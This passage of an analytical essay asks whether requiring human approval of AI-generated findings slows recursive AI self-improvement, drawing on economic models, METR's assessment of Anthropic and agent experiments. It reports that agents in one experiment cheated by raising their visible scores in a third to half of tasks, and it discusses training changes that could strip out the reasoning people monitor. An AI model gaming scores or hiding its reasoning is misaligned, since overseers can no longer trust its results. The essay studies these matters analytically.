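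### How often models arrive and how much each one gains

A fixed delay limits how many successors a company can produce in a year, but it doesn't limit how much better each one is than the last. With research ten times faster, the invented company produces about five models a year with the human step and seven without it. If each model is 20% better than the last on some measure, the score grows by a factor of 2.5 in a year with the human step and 3.6 without it.

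The company could make up the difference if each of its models improved by 29% instead of 20%. This is possible because its assistants can keep working while people decide, so more findings may be ready for each successor. Whether the extra findings add another nine percentage points depends on how quickly the assistants run out of good ideas.

The stages can also overlap. Suppose the company starts a new training run every 40 days, as soon as its chips are free. The latest model's findings are ready after 12 days of research, or after 32 if people spend 20 days deciding. Both are in time for the next run, so the human step doesn't delay any model. However, anything the assistants find in the last 20 days before a run has to wait for the following run.

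Delaying the training run itself has a similar weakness. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes requiring companies to test a new model for a fixed number of days before they use it internally, while letting them continue training. One reason is that delaying training would create an "algorithmic overhang", a stock of unused improvements that the next run could use all at once. The next model would arrive later and be a bigger jump, which could make it harder to test.

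Waiting before a new model may do research avoids that particular problem, but the previous model carries on in the meantime. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested such a wait in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The 126 days in the title are only about twice the length of a single wait, though the wait applies to each new frontier model. (A 14-day wait gave a delay of 37 days.)

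### Approval in batches and separate study

The calculations so far assume that the human step takes 20 days regardless of the number of findings. That is realistic if people approve findings in batches. They might read a summary and check how a small test model performed with all the changes together. A batch of 10,000 findings then takes about as long as a batch of 100. Chen and colleagues call this kind of approval a human on the loop.

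When engineers study each finding separately, the time they need depends on the number of findings. Suppose the invented company's engineers use their 20 days to study 100 findings, or five a day. The assistants originally needed 120 days to produce that many. If the assistants become ten times faster and the company still wants 100 findings for each model, the calculation is unchanged and the cycle takes 72 days. But if the assistants keep working for 120 days, they produce 1,000 findings, and the engineers need 200 days to study them.

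The engineers could instead study findings all year while the assistants work. At ten times the original speed, the assistants produce about 8.3 findings a day, and the engineers can study 60% of them. At a hundred times the original speed, the engineers can study only 6%. In this case the human step does limit how much each model gains, because most findings never reach a model. The model loses less than 94% of the possible gain if somebody can pick out the best findings before anyone studies them, but an assistant that does the picking has taken over part of the human step.

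Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies Amdahl's law to this kind of work. Liang treats a task as E separate decisions and adds up the human effort, H, that they need:

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

Here ν is the share of decisions that are new to the AI, for which a person has to specify what is wanted. The other three terms are the effort per decision needed to verify the AI's output, correct its errors and divide the task into suitable pieces. A better AI makes the terms in brackets smaller, but as long as any of them stays above zero, doubling the work still doubles the human effort.

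In Liang's simulation of 5,000 decisions, human effort per decision fell from 1.05 units when the AI guessed none of the person's intentions to 0.06 when it guessed 99% of them. Despite this seventeenfold reduction, total effort still grew in proportion to the size of the task. Liang acknowledges that this proportionality follows from the assumptions, and the simulation only confirms the algebra, so it isn't evidence of how engineers at AI companies spend their time.

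The proportionality could fail if its assumptions don't hold. If a computer can check the results, as with a mathematical proof or a program with good tests, the time people spend on verification can stop growing with the number of findings. A person might also settle many small decisions with one instruction. The tiling rule that Google used in training Gemini is an example of both, because people specified the goal once and software timed every candidate.

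People can also check at intervals. Liang considers a chain of steps in which any error spoils the result, and assumes people want each unchecked stretch to succeed at least 80% of the time. If every step is 99% reliable, they must check every 22 steps, since 0.99²² is just over 0.8. At 99.9% reliability, they can check every 223 steps. More reliable assistants therefore need less human time, provided people know how reliable the assistants are.

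Anthropic expects the problem to arise with code. It wrote that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

### When improvement sustains itself

Cycle times don't show whether gains will grow or shrink from one model to the next. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out the conditions under which AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration".

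The analysis starts from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. The model uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Here it is applied to algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when training to a given level of ability takes half as much computing. Progress accelerates if a 1% rise in efficiency leads people to find new improvements more than 1% faster. If the speedup is less than 1%, growth slows unless more researchers join. In past studies of industries from farming to computer chips, the speedup was well below 1%, because the easier discoveries come first.

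AI adds another loop. Better algorithms make the AI more capable, and a more capable AI finds more improvements. Progress accelerates by itself if the two loops together exceed one:

e₁ + (e₂ × e₃) > 1

In this condition, e₁ is the direct effect of existing efficiency on the rate of new improvements, e₂ is the effect of efficiency on the AI's capability, and e₃ is the effect of capability on the rate of improvement. With invented values of 0.4 for the direct effect and 0.5 for the AI loop, the total is 0.9 and progress gradually slows. If the AI loop rises to 0.7, the total is 1.1 and progress speeds up.

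Cunningham and colleagues argue that full automation of research would not guarantee the intelligence explosion that Good predicted, because ideas may become harder to find too quickly. They define research as automatable once AI can make improvements at least as good as people's for the same cost, which does not require people to leave the process. They note that companies might still employ people because of regulation. A rule requiring a human step would be one such regulation.

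Work that only people can do is one of several things that could weaken the AI loop as it runs. If AI lacks the judgement to choose worthwhile projects, each extra AI researcher adds less than the last while the number of people stays the same. A legal requirement for human approval adds another such task, even if AI could do it well.

The blog post *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model, in which AI quickly gets better at judging research, by treating the ability to judge whether a good test score reflects real value as a separate skill. In this version, AI can do nearly all white-collar work by June 2027 if it learns that skill as quickly as other research skills, and by February 2029 if it learns it at a sixth of the speed. The 20-month difference depends on an assumed rate of learning, but it is five times the four-month delay that Gould and Bostock calculated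 for a 60-day wait.

A shortage of chips could also slow the cycle. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Suppose the invented company spends 60 of its 120 research days on experiments that AI cannot shorten. If the rest of the research becomes ten times faster, the cycle takes 126 days with the human step and 106 without it. The human step then makes the cycle 19% longer, compared with 38% when AI could speed up all of the research.

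More thinking might make up for fewer experiments, for example if AI researchers chose their experiments better. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

AI may also be better at improving some parts of training than others, in which case progress could speed up and then stall. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI cuts one of them to a hundredth of that. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, which makes training almost twice as efficient, but further work on the improved process can save at most another 0.5 units. This is Amdahl's law applied to the amount of computing used. Some components also have a natural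 limit. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

In another version of the model, AI improves quickly at the narrow skills that AI research needs but more slowly at other work. The economy would then change less than one would expect from the research figures. The most detailed version also includes revenue. More capable AI earns more, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable still. A human step before each training run can slow this loop by delaying new products, but the company can still buy chips with revenue from its existing products.

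Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimate how close AI research is to self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their estimate, acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's staff said using AI made them about four times as productive, which works out to a 9% gain per point. At 15% per point, they would have become roughly ten times as productive.

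The economists think the fourfold figure is too high, which would put the true return further below the threshold. But they also think the return is rising, so the current return may be higher than the average since early 2025. In a METR note, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

In their equations, an improvement takes effect as soon as somebody finds it, so a human step can change the condition only if it weakens the link from more capable AI to better algorithms.

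### Whether delay changes the threshold

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds the delay. The model, from September, describes a company's whole research system, including its people, and asks whether a small improvement leads to a larger or a smaller one in the next cycle. The answer depends on a reproduction number, much like the number that shows whether an epidemic is growing:

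R = χa/σ

The recursive gain, a, is how strongly a better AI would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way. The share of that gain that reaches a successor after testing, approval and training is χ, and σ measures how quickly further progress becomes harder. Improvements grow from cycle to cycle if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

The delay, τ, is the time before an improvement in AI capability returns as more productive research. It does not appear in R, so a longer delay cannot move a research system from one side of the threshold to the other. It changes the pace. Near the threshold, Burtsev gives the growth rate of a small improvement as approximately

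growth rate = vσ(R − 1) / (1 + vσRτ)

where v is the speed of research. The top line decides whether the improvement grows or fades, and τ is only in the bottom line. When R is exactly 1, the growth rate is zero whatever the delay.

However fast research becomes, the delay keeps the growth rate below ln(R)/τ, where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose R is 1.5 and τ is the length of the invented company's cycle. At that limit, the effect of a small improvement would double every 123 days with a 72-day cycle and every 89 days with a 52-day cycle. The human step slows the growth but doesn't prevent it. If R is 0.9, improvements fade with either cycle length.

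The speed of progress can vary widely even when the delay is fixed. Burtsev ran four scenarios with a delay of half a year and different recursive gains. The time between human-level AI and superintelligence fell from about 53 years with the weakest gain to less than half a year with the strongest, which is shorter than the delay itself. The dates in these scenarios depend on arbitrary values for the two levels of AI, so they are not forecasts.

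A human step can still bring R below 1 if people turn down enough useful findings. Suppose a/σ is 1.5 and 80% of the gain remains after the human step, so that R is 1.2. If the reviewers can't keep up and only 60% remains, R falls to 0.9. Studying every finding separately could bring R below 1 when the assistants produce far more than people can read, but approving findings in batches usually would not.

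Human review could also make R larger. Burtsev points out that a highly autonomous process may waste much of its potential gain because its results fail later tests or never reach a successor. People who catch failures early and efficiently move good findings into the next model would increase the share of the gain that survives. A skilled human step could therefore make improvement more self-sustaining even if it lengthens each cycle.

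Progress can be fast without being self-sustaining, for example when a company buys more chips, so METR's later estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled doesn't show that R is above 1. Companies also learn from one another. In Burtsev's model, several companies can each be below the threshold while the group as a whole is above it, so strict review at one company might make little difference to the others.

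### What makes the human step decisive or negligible

The invented company's 20 days can matter a lot or very little, depending on the other stages. In each of these variations, AI speeds up research a hundredfold wherever it can.

| Variation | With human step | Without it | How many times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training takes 4 days | 25.2 days | 5.2 days | 4.8 |
| The improvement needs no training run | 21.2 days | 1.2 days | 18 |
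| Training takes 4 days and people decide in one | 6.2 days | 5.2 days | 1.2 |
| Training takes 40 days, and 60 days of experiments cannot be shortened | 120.6 days | 100.6 days | 1.2 |

The human step determines how fast the research cycle runs when research and training are both very fast but people take as long as before to make decisions. The extreme case is an improvement to the software around a model, because it needs no training run.

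The human step is a small part of the research cycle when experiments and training runs are long. It adds very little time if people approve large batches of findings in a day, and it may add none if they can decide while the chips are busy with an earlier model. To stop improvement from sustaining itself, people would have to hold back enough useful findings to bring R below 1, however long they took to decide on the rest.

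A company has the most to gain from hurrying its reviewers when they slow the research cycle the most. If research is a hundred times faster and training takes 40 days, cutting the human step from 20 days to one shortens the cycle by about a third. If training takes only four days, the same cut shortens the cycle by about three quarters.

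## What has been measured where people still apply the findings

At AI companies, models already write code and run experiments, but people decide what goes into the next training run. If research at these companies has sped up anyway, the human step as they practise it has not kept research at its old pace. Their progress is the closest thing to a test of whether this step slows research, but no company has run the same research with and without it for comparison.

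### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, mostly for analysing the data.

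METR also saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released, but did not ask to try those models itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that one of the most useful dates in the assessment was the day a model became available to most employees. Public release dates are a misleading guide to the pace of improvement because a model can help to build its successor before the public knows it exists.

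The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Benchmark score, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Benchmark score, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Benchmark score, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
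| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on choices such as how to model the spread of task difficulty, and Brinsa notes that most of the alternatives METR tried fitted the data about equally well. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 is therefore a better guide than the confidence interval to how uncertain the benchmark result is, and a value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

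Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the newest internal models raised Anthropic's earlier published estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Including these models makes a lasting change in pace more plausible. With public models alone, one could still argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace.

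METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later pace look more impressive than it is. The newest models are approaching the maximum score on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

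METR based its overall judgement on more than these scores, but most of the other evidence is secret. Most of the team agreed on a figure of about two. That figure applies to well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the answer is right. METR was unsure how far the gains extend to open-ended work.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A company can speed up for reasons other than AI assistants, such as hiring. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. This estimate was subjective and very uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share, and one employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

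If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then on the simplest reading AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one. With the same 80% share, AI alone would have raised it to 1.24 times if the true overall increase was to 1.3 times, and to 2.6 times if the pace actually tripled.

Any of these would be evidence against the idea that research must stay at its old speed as long as people apply the findings. They don't show how fast Anthropic would have moved without people. The benchmark scores would look the same whether its researchers were holding the pace at twice the old speed when it could have been four times, or were responsible for much of the gain because they chose good experiments.

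Anthropic's pace is also not evidence of how fast the work would go under a strict legal requirement, because the company can decide how closely people look at each finding and can relax the checks when they become a nuisance. A law that made engineers study every finding separately could slow the work much more. Benchmark scores also don't measure whether the engineers caught anything dangerous.

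### What people still do at Anthropic

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Staff reported "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. For now, the acceleration comes mainly from AI helping people do research.

Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR that writing the code for a single idea could take a day or two, so researchers left some experiments undone. Now that AI does the implementation, they try far more ideas. A person still chooses each idea and interprets the result, but the work between those two steps takes people much less time.

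In its June essay, Anthropic describes the same division of labour. An engineer can give Claude a vaguely specified problem and leave the method to it, but Claude is much weaker at choosing which goals are worth pursuing. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a short description and access to the computers. Claude found the setting that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which would normally have taken a person two or three days.

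The best Claude model beat researchers' choices 64% of the time in a test that used only moments at which the researcher had taken a detour. When Anthropic repeated the test with 127 moments at which the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's only about 20% of the time. People still do better than Claude when they already know what to do next, so the value of their judgement depends on how often that is the case.

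Anthropic reported in June that it was producing so much code that human review had become a bottleneck. Claude now reads every proposed change before it can enter the company's codebase. When Anthropic tested this automated review on past changes, it found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its website. Automated review can therefore make up for only some of the shortage of human attention. Anthropic's employees also come up with more ideas and tools with AI than the company has the capacity to pursue.

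*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR nonetheless found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. These findings are compatible because a queue for code review can delay a company's work without stopping it from going faster than last year, especially if the company keeps shortening the queue.

Outsiders can't check how METR reached that conclusion, because Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

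### What Anthropic redacted

The terms of the assessment allowed Anthropic to remove any information that was not already public. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some of it could show how much the human step slows research, for instance if experiments regularly wait for someone to approve them. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

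Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His argument that the redacted details could help other companies go faster is some evidence about how recursive improvement works. If a rival's engineers could speed up their research by reading about Anthropic's methods, the speedup depends on the knowledge and how it is used, not on which model or person first produced it.

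METR disclosed two further problems. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capability research and safety. One member of METR's team had also discussed a job with Anthropic, then received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

### Why eight times as much code is not eight times as much research

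Anthropic's own figures sound much more dramatic than METR's. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. By May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a few percent before February 2025. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes for one class of errors, work that the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years.

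Those fixes show one reason code volume overstates progress. Anthropic says Claude does work that otherwise would not have happened, including clean-up jobs people had long put off. Completing four years' worth of postponed repairs in a month is useful, but it doesn't bring a company's next model four years closer. Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

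Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who was giving a personal opinion that some colleagues dispute, tried to work out what the eightfold figure implies for research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. In a standard economic model, their total output is

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If code increases eightfold and the other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of 8. Extra code adds less and less if nobody has more time to think about what it should do. The 2.8 figure hardly changes with different assumptions about how well code can replace other work.

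But the formula still counts every line as equally useful, and Kwa gives three reasons why this may be wrong.

- AI may use more lines to do the same job. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, the same programmers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. With a middle value of 1.8, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4, and research output rises by a factor of roughly two.
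- People may ask for things they would never have bothered to write themselves. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, and a complete rewrite of a project's statistics for a single check.
- Researchers may simply enjoy writing code with AI and spend too much time on it.

Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone made each researcher about 2.5 times as productive. AI may also help with work other than coding, which would raise the figure. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, the median answer in a March survey of 130 researchers, but such answers are unreliable. The programmers in METR's trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, although they had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff and used much weaker models.

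### From a faster researcher to a faster company

If researchers work 2.5 times as fast, the company's research speeds up by less than that, because it also needs chips for experiments. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research depends on labour to the power of 0.55 and on computing to the power of 0.45. If computing stays the same, researchers have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the speed of the company's research.

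Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result in three steps and gets a much larger figure for the researchers. She did not take part in the assessment.

1. Better models come from better algorithms and from more training compute. Training compute has not been growing any faster, so the improvement in algorithms must have sped up by more than the overall pace. Cotra allows for uncertainty about AI's share and assumes a factor of two to three.
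2. Better algorithms in turn need both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the gain, which is four to nine times.
3. The easiest discoveries come first. After several months at the faster pace, each new improvement needs more work, so AI has to help even more just to keep the pace up. Cotra's guess for the current figure is about ten times.

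This is close to the result of informal emoji polls in October, in which Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra stresses that her own figure could be far off. Kwa's lower estimate covers an earlier period and only includes help with code.

Cotra's calculation implies that a tenfold gain for individual researchers produces only a doubling for the company. In her model, the difference comes from a limited supply of chips and from discoveries getting harder to make, not from the human step. The tenfold gain includes researchers' decisions, because she describes it as though they could think, read and speak ten times as fast. If people still take as long as before to decide what to apply, either the rest of their work must have sped up by more than ten times or her estimate is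 too high.

### The August risk report and the threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In Cotra's summary, it has two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect a rate of model improvement twice that of the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research. Second, it must be plausible that the cause is the automation of research rather than faster growth in computing or other inputs. The threshold can therefore be met even if people approve every finding.

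Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). Brinsa writes that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two, and that the company thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low but still called a factor above two "plausible". METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

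METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR had found a related fault in Anthropic's February report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence did not establish it. The argument relied on a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before fully automating it. A company that watches only for full automation could miss most of the acceleration that happens while people are still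 involved.

Anthropic's public position changed quickly in November. In the filing for its stock-market launch, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November, and Cotra concluded from it that Anthropic had already met the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had done so. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

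The announcement does not confirm METR's measurement, because the policy treats an expected doubling like an observed one. Anthropic could meet the threshold without accepting that AI had already doubled its pace. This caution may be justified, since the two comparisons use different baselines. METR compared the current pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy compares it with the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much. If Anthropic sustained a faster pace in earlier years, its current pace could be twice METR's average but less than twice the policy's baseline.

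### A research agent that rewrites its own code

The data from Anthropic can't separate people's contribution from AI's, but smaller experiments can show what happens when people are less involved. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let a research agent be rewritten repeatedly for eight days with nobody approving the changes. They work at Weco AI, which sells such agents.

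AIDE² improves the software around a language model and leaves the model's weights unchanged. This software selects which solution to work on next, what to keep in memory and which answer to submit. One agent proposes a new version of another agent's code. The new version attempts a fixed set of tasks, such as training a small machine-learning model, finding good solutions to scheduling-type puzzles, or improving the software around another AI. If it scores higher than the best version so far, it becomes the version edited in the next round.

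People made all their decisions before the run began. They picked the tasks and the language models, set the budget for each task, and wrote the rule for accepting a new version. To make the grade hard to cheat, they based it on separate data that the agent never sees, rather than on the score it can see while it works on a task. The budget covers both language model use and computing, so a new version can't win just by spending more.

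Over the eight days, the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks. The final version also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the original tasks.

Srikanth and colleagues also tested the agents on a kind of task not used in the selection, and measured how often they cheated by raising their visible score without solving the problem. The rate fell from 55% to 32% during the run, although nobody had asked for this improvement. The engineers' agent cheated 39% of the time. Careful grading seems to have partly replaced the human step of rejecting bad findings, but an agent that cheats about a third of the time still needs supervision.

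The experiment is weaker evidence for recursive improvement than its title suggests, because the agent that proposed the rewrites never changed during the main run. This was the engineers' own agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while the agents it edited ran on a cheaper Gemini model. The improved agents therefore did not use their new abilities to improve themselves further. When Srikanth and colleagues put one of them in charge of the rewriting, it kept producing useful changes, but they could not show that it did so better than the engineers' agent, which would be necessary for recursive improvement to compound.

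For the same reason, the contrast between eight days and two years is misleading. The fast run depended on the tool that the engineers had spent two years building. Results also varied between attempts, with two further runs accepting only two and four rewrites. The gains were uneven too, as a version from the middle of the main run did better than the final one on two of the four outside benchmarks.

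### A month of research steered by people

*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a second experiment, in which people stayed involved throughout and used AI agents to compete in the Virtual Cell Challenge. Teams had to predict how human cells would react if scientists turned down the activity of each of 300 genes. No team had such data on the families these cells came from, so the language models behind the agents could not have learned the answers.

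The competition gave each team only two official scores a day. The agents ran 4,550 experiments in 34 days but received 47 official results. Between official results, they had to rely on their own scoring program. Its first version overstated the official score by a factor of three, and its correlation with the official results was only 0.24. The agents rebuilt the program whenever its scores disagreed with the official ones, and later versions reached a correlation of up to 0.88.

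One researcher steered the agents by chat, and the software's developers could also edit it during the campaign. No one retrained the language models. The team's official score rose from 0.104 to 0.234, which moved it from 608th place to 123rd out of 1,458. On a final test with new cells, which the organisers scored only once, the team came 102nd out of 807. The campaign cost about $7,700 in computing and model use.

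The researcher's most valuable contribution was noticing in the official results that one of the six measures averaged into the score had stayed at zero in every entry. That measure gave zero for any error above a certain limit, so the agents could not tell whether their changes were bringing them closer to it. After the researcher pointed this out, the system began to track the raw error as well. The next big advance raised the score by 0.045, about a third of the improvement in the whole campaign. Wang and colleagues found that interpreting results in this way helped more than suggesting methods.

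The campaign also includes a small example of a human step that slowed the work. In the second week, each official submission still needed the researcher's approval, and the agents held their candidates back until one looked clearly better. The team received one official result in about a week, when the rules would have allowed 14, and made no progress on the leaderboard. The researcher later made it a standing rule to use both submissions allowed each day. New best scores then came almost daily, but a major software update arrived the same day as the rule, so it is impossible to say how much of the gain came from removing the delay.

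Requiring approval hurt the agents' work here because they needed the information from each official result. A person who is slow to approve a training run could similarly harm a company's research, since the company learns from each run which of its small-scale results hold at larger scale.

The researcher needed to send only a few short messages a day, and one of the new best scores followed almost a day without any. The researcher had to state only once the rules that could be written down, such as the one about submissions, but had to repeat judgements about where to direct effort and computing, even after the team built a tool to help the agents make them.

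Wang and colleagues had no comparison team of agents working without people, and they say a campaign of this length can't be repeated as a controlled study. The agents might have noticed the zero themselves a few days later. The evidence also comes from one campaign with one researcher, who may have been unusually good or bad at steering.

The two experiments can't be compared directly either, because they used different tasks, models and software. Agents trained models in both, so neither fully tests a frozen assistant. But the results suggest that people are more useful when agents lack a reliable score. AIDE² could get a reliable grade for every new version, and it improved for eight days without human help. The virtual-cell agents worked for long stretches with a score that was sometimes wrong, and a person looking at the rare official results noticed that one measure was giving the agents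 no guidance.

Research at a leading AI company varies in how easy it is to score. A faster kernel, like the one AlphaEvolve found for Gemini, is easy to time, so a person adds little after setting the goal. A new way of training a large model is much harder to score, because the only full test is a training run so expensive that a company can afford few of them.

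## Whether people can judge the findings they apply

The engineers who decide what goes into a training run can keep a bad finding out only if they recognise that it is bad. The time they spend reviewing it is a poor predictor of whether they will spot the problem. An hour of reading won't reveal a flaw that only appears in a trained model, while a program may need only a second to catch an error that a tired reviewer would miss.

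### What a benchmark gain leaves open

Suppose an assistant suggests rewarding a model for shorter answers late in its training. In a small test, the model's score on a programming benchmark rises by two points. An engineer then has to decide whether to use the method to train the next model.

She can check that the method works by repeating the test, trying new programming problems and seeing whether the gain survives in a larger model. Understanding why it works is harder. Long answers may have given the model more chances to make mistakes, or the benchmark may cut off long answers, in which case the model has not become any better at programming. It is hardest to foresee what else the method will change. A model rewarded for brevity might leave out warnings that its answer could be wrong, or the reasoning that people read to monitor it.

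The two extra points show only that the method works on the models and problems she tested. They can't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same score, and the score doesn't measure whether the model leaves out doubts. She could measure how often the model admits uncertainty, but only if she thinks to do so. Understanding the method would help her because it would suggest where to look for side effects.

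Some findings need much less judgement. Google's engineers could safely use AlphaEvolve's tiling rule without knowing why it was fast, because the rule could not change the answers. They would not have that guarantee with a method that alters what a model learns.

### How well experts predict what will work

An engineer with more proposals than she can test has to guess which ones are promising. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, measured how well experts do this. They took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting past a chatbot's safety training, and removed the results. They then asked 25 specialists in language processing to pick which idea had won on more of the benchmarks. Five specialists judged each of 45 pairs, taking about nine minutes per judgement.

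The majority vote of the five specialists picked the winner in 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance. The specialists also agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. Their individual answers matched the majority 75% of the time, compared with 69% for five people guessing at random. Counting only the best specialist on each topic raised the accuracy to 60%, but Wen and colleagues identified the best specialists from the same answers, which biases that figure upward.

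Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up older papers. It was right 64.4% of the time, while leading models without that training did about as well as chance. Unlike the trained model, people were often misled when the more mathematically complicated idea failed. That is worrying when they have to judge an assistant that can produce impressive mathematics on request.

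The experiment probably understates how well engineers at an AI company can judge ideas. The sample was small, and Wen and colleagues had picked difficult pairs. An engineer also knows her own company's systems and can run a small test before deciding. No one asked the specialists which ideas might be dangerous. But the result suggests that people who only read proposals would not filter out many useless ones. AI systems have the same difficulty. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) notes that most AI research agents choose which ideas to keep by running every candidate.

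### Why a proof is easier to check than a training method

People can judge an AI's finding much better when it comes with a proof. A recent example concerns the minimum spanning tree. If every possible cable route between towns has a price, this is the cheapest set of routes that connects all the towns. Computer scientists had wanted for decades to find it in linear time, meaning the work grows only in proportion to the size of the network. They had one method that did this by making random choices, and another that came extremely close without them.

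On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a linear-time method that needs no randomness. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The AI was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers carefully verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on the same problem.

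Khanna, Putterman and Song simplified the argument as well as approving the result. To do this, they had to work out which parts of the argument mattered, and their clearer version made the result easier for others to use. *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026) cited their work before the end of the month. This is a lopsided form of the co-improvement that Weston and Foerster recommend, since the AI supplied nearly all the ideas.

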